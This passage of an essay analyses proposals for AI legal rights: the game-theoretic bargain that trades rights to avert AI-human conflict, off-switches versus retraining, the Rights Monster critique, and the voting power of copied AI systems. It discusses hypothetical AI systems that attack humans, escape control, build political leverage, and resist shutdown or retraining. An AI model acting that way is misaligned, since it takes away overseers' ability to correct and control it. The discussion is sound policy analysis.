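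Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some payoffs. In one version of the game, humans make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 from obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans keep 3,500. Salib and Goldstein then reduce the prize for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to stay peaceful, and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so there is no longer enough to satisfy both.

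Trade avoids this problem because it benefits both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Today it could not enforce that deal, and its owner could take the payment. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. In their example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. Peace is therefore worth more to both sides once they expect to make at least 1,667 trades, which are worth 5,001 to each.

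A contract between the two sides not to fight would not be enough, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller agreements, such as a contract for one vaccine.

### Whether the promises would be credible

Even with these rights, war remains possible. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by doing nothing (0), so each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help build that trust. People would be giving up some of the profit from AI systems they could still fully control, and a costly promise is easier to believe than a free one.

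The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if both sides discount future trades very little. Suppose each side values the next trade at a fraction d of the present one, either because it prefers to have things sooner or because trade might break down. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − d), so no number of trades is worth more than 5,000 unless d is above 0.9994.

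How much the two sides must value the future depends on how often they trade. If they trade once a day, peace is still the better choice when they discount the future by up to about 20% a year, but that limit falls to about 0.7% if they trade once a month. For the bargain to hold, trade must therefore be frequent, or large compared with what an attack could seize.

The proposal also depends on trade having no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack at that point, and so a reason to attack a little earlier, before the other did. Trade may eventually end if AI systems are better at everything and humans run out of things to sell them.

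Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to save its chips for more valuable work. But this fails if the AI is short of something humans need to live, such as energy, because it would then have a reason to take ours. Peace would depend on which resource was scarce, and the law can do little to change that.

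The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but neither side could copy itself or expect to become far more capable than the other within a few years. Trade has also failed to prevent wars, including the one between Britain and Germany in 1914.

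The model treats humanity as a single player, which leaves out a political problem. The company that owns an AI system would lose some of its income if the system could work for itself, while everybody would benefit from avoiding a war. By the reasoning behind Licon's prediction, a few owners with a lot to lose should usually defeat a public whose members each gain a little safety, so a legislature could reject the bargain even if it would be good for humanity.

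In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, the poor distrust any benefit that the elite can later withdraw. AI systems with property but no vote would have a similar reason for distrust. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would have little reason to withdraw rights that make them richer, and that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote. But mutual benefit is not always enough to protect rights. Being essential to Louisiana's economy did not protect the rights of Black workers there after 1898.

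### Whether the rights would give AI systems leverage

An AI system that could keep its earnings could also spend them on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a system used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer needed humans or feared them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, with heavy penalties for breaking them. AI systems would have to report to regulators, and they could not invest in weapons or political influence or improve their own abilities without human supervision. Salib and Goldstein argue that such duties work only if a system has rights, because a court cannot fine a system that owns nothing.

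The ban on political influence would be the hardest to enforce. Suppose an AI system employed 50,000 people to maintain its servers. Those people would vote and lobby to protect their jobs, even if the system never spent a dollar on politics. So the bargain would give AI systems human allies even if every system obeyed the law. Politicians who wanted to withdraw the rights would face opposition from human voters, which would make the rights more secure but also make a mistake harder to correct. Salib and Goldstein consider this risk and expect people to unite against AI systems after a serious attack. People would be less likely to unite in response to a slow loss of control.

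This argument fits the leverage account better than any other argument for AI rights, because humans would grant the rights to avoid the danger of refusing, whatever the systems' moral status.

### Rights as a convention

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a flexible bundle of obligations that a community can adapt to each practical problem. The proposal does not depend on a threat or on consciousness.

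Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, discusses two earlier examples, an AI system that has escaped its owner's control and an "orphan" whose owner has disappeared. In both cases a victim may have nobody to sue. A legislature could let victims sue the orphan system and collect from any money it held, without giving it a right to free speech or to keep running. Maritime law has long allowed something similar, since a creditor can sue a ship itself and a court can seize and sell it, even if the owner is abroad.

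A court can seize a ship because it is in the harbour, but an escaped AI system might have copies in a dozen countries and no bank account, and declaring it a person would not help anybody find it. If an orphaned system does have money, a court could appoint a human receiver to pay the victims and shut the system down without making it a person.

Brensing proposes setting up a legal structure before anything goes wrong. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a holding company under human control would own it and bear the final responsibility. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development. Like Delaware's AIC, the arrangement keeps an owner above the system. Its weak point is that the holding company could also have limited liability and little money.

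Chesterman points out that AI systems do not need personhood to do business, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws already recognise contracts that software makes. Those laws bind the person or company using the software, so they do not help when there is no such person or company. They also would not let an AI system keep what it earned, as Salib and Goldstein's bargain requires it to.

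*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights resemble corporate rights more than human rights, and that corporate rights have mainly weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. This history is too simple, since corporate rights also protected newspapers and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. But the comparison does show a weakness in treating personhood as a convention. A community can revise a convention only while it controls that convention, and American legislatures lost much of their control over companies when courts gave companies constitutional rights.

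### Rights based on moral status

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider AI systems that might one day be natural persons. A government creates a company by registering it and can dissolve it, whereas a birth certificate recognises somebody who already exists. Alexander and Simon call this recognition legal identity. A government can refuse it to a human being without making them any less of a person.

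They think the same should apply to an AI system that met the right criteria. The possible criteria they list are reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a firm inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. They leave lawmakers to decide which of these are necessary. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they don't recommend building systems that would. They describe their work as a "plan B" in case somebody builds one.

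A system that qualified would have a right to "continuity of existence", similar to a human's right to life. Several prominent people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, have warned that such rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous AI system. Alexander and Simon reply by distinguishing a kill-switch, which destroys the system, from an off-switch, which pauses it and saves its current state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that somebody can restart it later.

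Some argue that pausing an AI system restricts its liberty but does not end its existence. The law already lets governments restrict human liberty to protect the public, through quarantine, pretrial detention and compulsory psychiatric treatment, as long as they follow a fair procedure. On this view, the law could therefore require every AI person to have an off-switch. A pause may even be less harmful than detention, because a detained human lives through the lost time.

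AI systems could have rights and still have an off-switch. In an emergency, when a court hearing might come too late, officials could pause the system first and justify it afterwards, as they often do with quarantine. It would be harder to prevent a pause from becoming permanent. A paused system is in much the same position as a deleted one if nobody has a duty to review its case or pay for its storage.

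Retraining is a bigger problem, because a developer whose system misbehaves usually wants to change it rather than keep it in storage. Alexander and Simon suggest that continuity of existence might include a right to a single, unified identity. Retraining that replaced a system's goals could violate that right even though the system never stopped running. A law that allowed pauses but forbade retraining without consent would leave developers with much less control than they have now.

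Alexander and Simon suggest that a system that could not be aligned with human values probably would not meet the moral criteria for personhood, so it would have no right against being switched off. That is reassuring for safety, but the rights would then mostly protect the systems that people have least reason to switch off. The criteria would also treat AI systems differently from human beings, who remain persons even when they behave badly. A system that could suffer but had no morals would need some other protection, perhaps like the welfare laws that protect animals without making them persons.

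Salib and Goldstein's game suggests another problem, because it counts even a shutdown as an attack. A system cannot pursue its goals while it is switched off, and it may doubt that anyone will switch it back on. Alexander and Simon think a system with secure rights would be more willing to accept a pause. They compare it to a suspect who comes to the police station voluntarily, whom most officers would prefer to a minefield. That is plausible, but it depends on the system believing that the review would be fair, and nobody has tested whether a system would believe this.

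### The case against in The Rights Monster

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, make the most detailed case against AI personhood in *The Rights Monster* (2026), which rejects both natural and juristic personhood for AI systems. Their case does not depend on what the systems are made of. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel calls it inappropriate to rule out AI personhood just because a system runs on silicon.

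Hoel and Aguirre base their argument against natural personhood for AI on consciousness. They think human beings have natural rights because each of us is a lasting subject of good and bad experiences. An AI system would need the same kind of unified, lasting consciousness to have such rights, and they think the architecture of current neural networks makes any consciousness unlikely.

They add that even a conscious AI system would probably have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because today's leading systems work as swarms. One model can run as thousands of instances at once, each of which may take on a different character and then stop. If one instance promises to deliver a report and shuts down an hour later, it is unclear whether the promise binds the other instances, the model, or nobody. If the instances had experiences, it would be just as unclear how many subjects there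 were.

Alexander and Simon accept much of this, and agree that a model's recurring personality is not a persistent identity in the sense that matters for responsibility. But they think some robots could pass the test, such as one that has its own long-term memory, runs on hardware that serves no other system, and cannot be backed up. Swarms are therefore a good reason to refuse natural personhood to current language models, but not to every AI system engineers might build.

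Salib and Goldstein would answer that none of this affects their proposal, because a system that can plan and fight is dangerous whether or not it is conscious, and companies make contracts without being conscious. Hoel and Aguirre direct their second argument at this kind of juristic personhood. They expect almost any right to lead to further rights, until humans lose control to a "rights monster". Their closest example is the machine-only corporation, a company with no humans in it that is run by an AI system.

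They cite Delaware's AIC as a step in that direction and write that it would in practice give the AI agent rights like a corporation's. The draft text does not support this, because only the owner can sue, and the owner can replace the agent. Their concern is more justified if owners stop paying attention to what their agents do.

The history of American companies gives some support to the slippery slope argument, but companies took nearly 170 years to get from their first Supreme Court victory to a right to political spending, and they still cannot vote. AI systems could gain rights faster because they could work on lawsuits day and night, but judges and legislators would still have to agree to each step.

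Hoel and Aguirre want every AI system to be registered, to be controlled by a natural person, and to make decisions that people can read in court. These rules would address the problem of missing owners without creating new legal persons. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would be an attractive way to avoid creating beings that suffer, but scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, so a developer could not be sure that a design had worked.

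The two sides disagree most about whether humans can stay in control. If governments can keep a natural person in charge of every powerful system, they don't need a bargain, and AI property rights would only add to the danger. If some systems escape control, Hoel and Aguirre's rules would give those systems no reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein's bargain might, though only for systems that still needed something from humans. It seems sensible to try for control first, but Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant rights before systems become dangerous, so a government that waits to see whether control fails may no longer be able to make credible promises.

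### Votes for systems that can be copied

The case for letting AI systems vote is strongest if they have moral status. A being that matters for its own sake and must obey the law seems to have a claim to help choose who makes it. But Brakel points out that the rule of one person, one vote assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons.

If c copies of AI systems and h humans each cast one vote, the copies cast c/(c + h) of the votes. About 160 million people vote in a US presidential election.

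| Copies that vote | Copies' share of all votes |
|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1% |
| 16 million | 9% |
| 160 million | 50% |
| 1.6 billion | 91% |

Far fewer than 160 million copies could decide an election. If 160 million people voted and split 51% to 49%, the gap would be 3.2 million votes. Copies of one model would probably vote alike, so slightly more than 3.2 million of them could reverse the result with about 2% of the total vote. If running each copy long enough to vote cost a dollar, the total would be about $3.2 million, less than Leading the Future spent on its losing Senate race in South Carolina.

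A child takes eighteen years to reach voting age and may not vote as its parents hoped. A developer could add voters by copying a model, and could first ask the model how it would vote, so a secret ballot would not protect the model's independence. Giving AI systems the vote would therefore, in practice, give the political leverage to the company that trained them.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that if digital minds mattered morally and were cheap to produce, their combined interests could outweigh those of humanity, even if each one counted for no more than a human being. They warn that ignoring those interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humans. For example, a voting rule that is fair to each new mind could leave humans with almost no say.

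### Ways to limit the effect of copying

One way to stop developers from gaining votes by copying a model is to give each model a single vote, however many copies are running. But developers could still gain votes by training many slightly different variants of a model, each with its own vote. Officials would need a rule for when two models count as different voters, and every developer would have a reason to get around it.

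Weighted votes would deal with both copies and variants. Suppose the law limited AI systems to a share s of the total vote. If there were h human voters and c AI voters, each AI vote would count as (s × h)/((1 − s) × c) of a human vote. With 160 million humans, 160 million AI copies and a limit of 10%, each AI vote would count as one-ninth of a human vote. Making more copies would reduce the weight of each AI vote and leave the AI systems' total share unchanged.

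However, that total would still equal about 17.8 million human votes, far more than the 3.2 million margin in the example. The limit would have to be below 2% to prevent a united bloc of copies from reversing that result, and even then the copies could decide a closer race. A limit low enough to be safe would give AI systems little influence. A limit would also shift the problem to competition between developers, because a company could increase its share of the 10% by making more copies than its rivals.

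Governments could instead limit copying. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because the AI population could quickly grow much larger than the human one. Requiring a licence for each copy and a long wait before it could vote would stop anyone from creating voters just before an election. Officials would have to find unlicensed copies, including those on computers abroad, though these copies would have trouble registering to vote. Lobbyists would also target the licensing office, because whoever controlled it would control the size of the electorate.

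The simplest remedy is to give AI systems some civil rights but not the vote. Salib and Goldstein call political rights "probably superfluous" for their purposes. American law already treats foreign nationals this way. They can own property and sue in court, but they cannot vote in federal elections or spend money on them. A similar rule for AI systems would deny them the leverage that comes from votes and election spending, and leave the bargain over trade intact. AI systems could still persuade people in conversation, and their human employees and customers might take their side.

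This remedy would be unfair to any AI system that turned out to have moral status, because the system would depend on humans to defend its rights, as animals and rivers do. But a legislature that wrongly denied AI systems the vote could correct the mistake later. Wrongly giving the vote to 160 million copies would be harder to reverse, because the copies would make up half the electorate and could vote against losing it.
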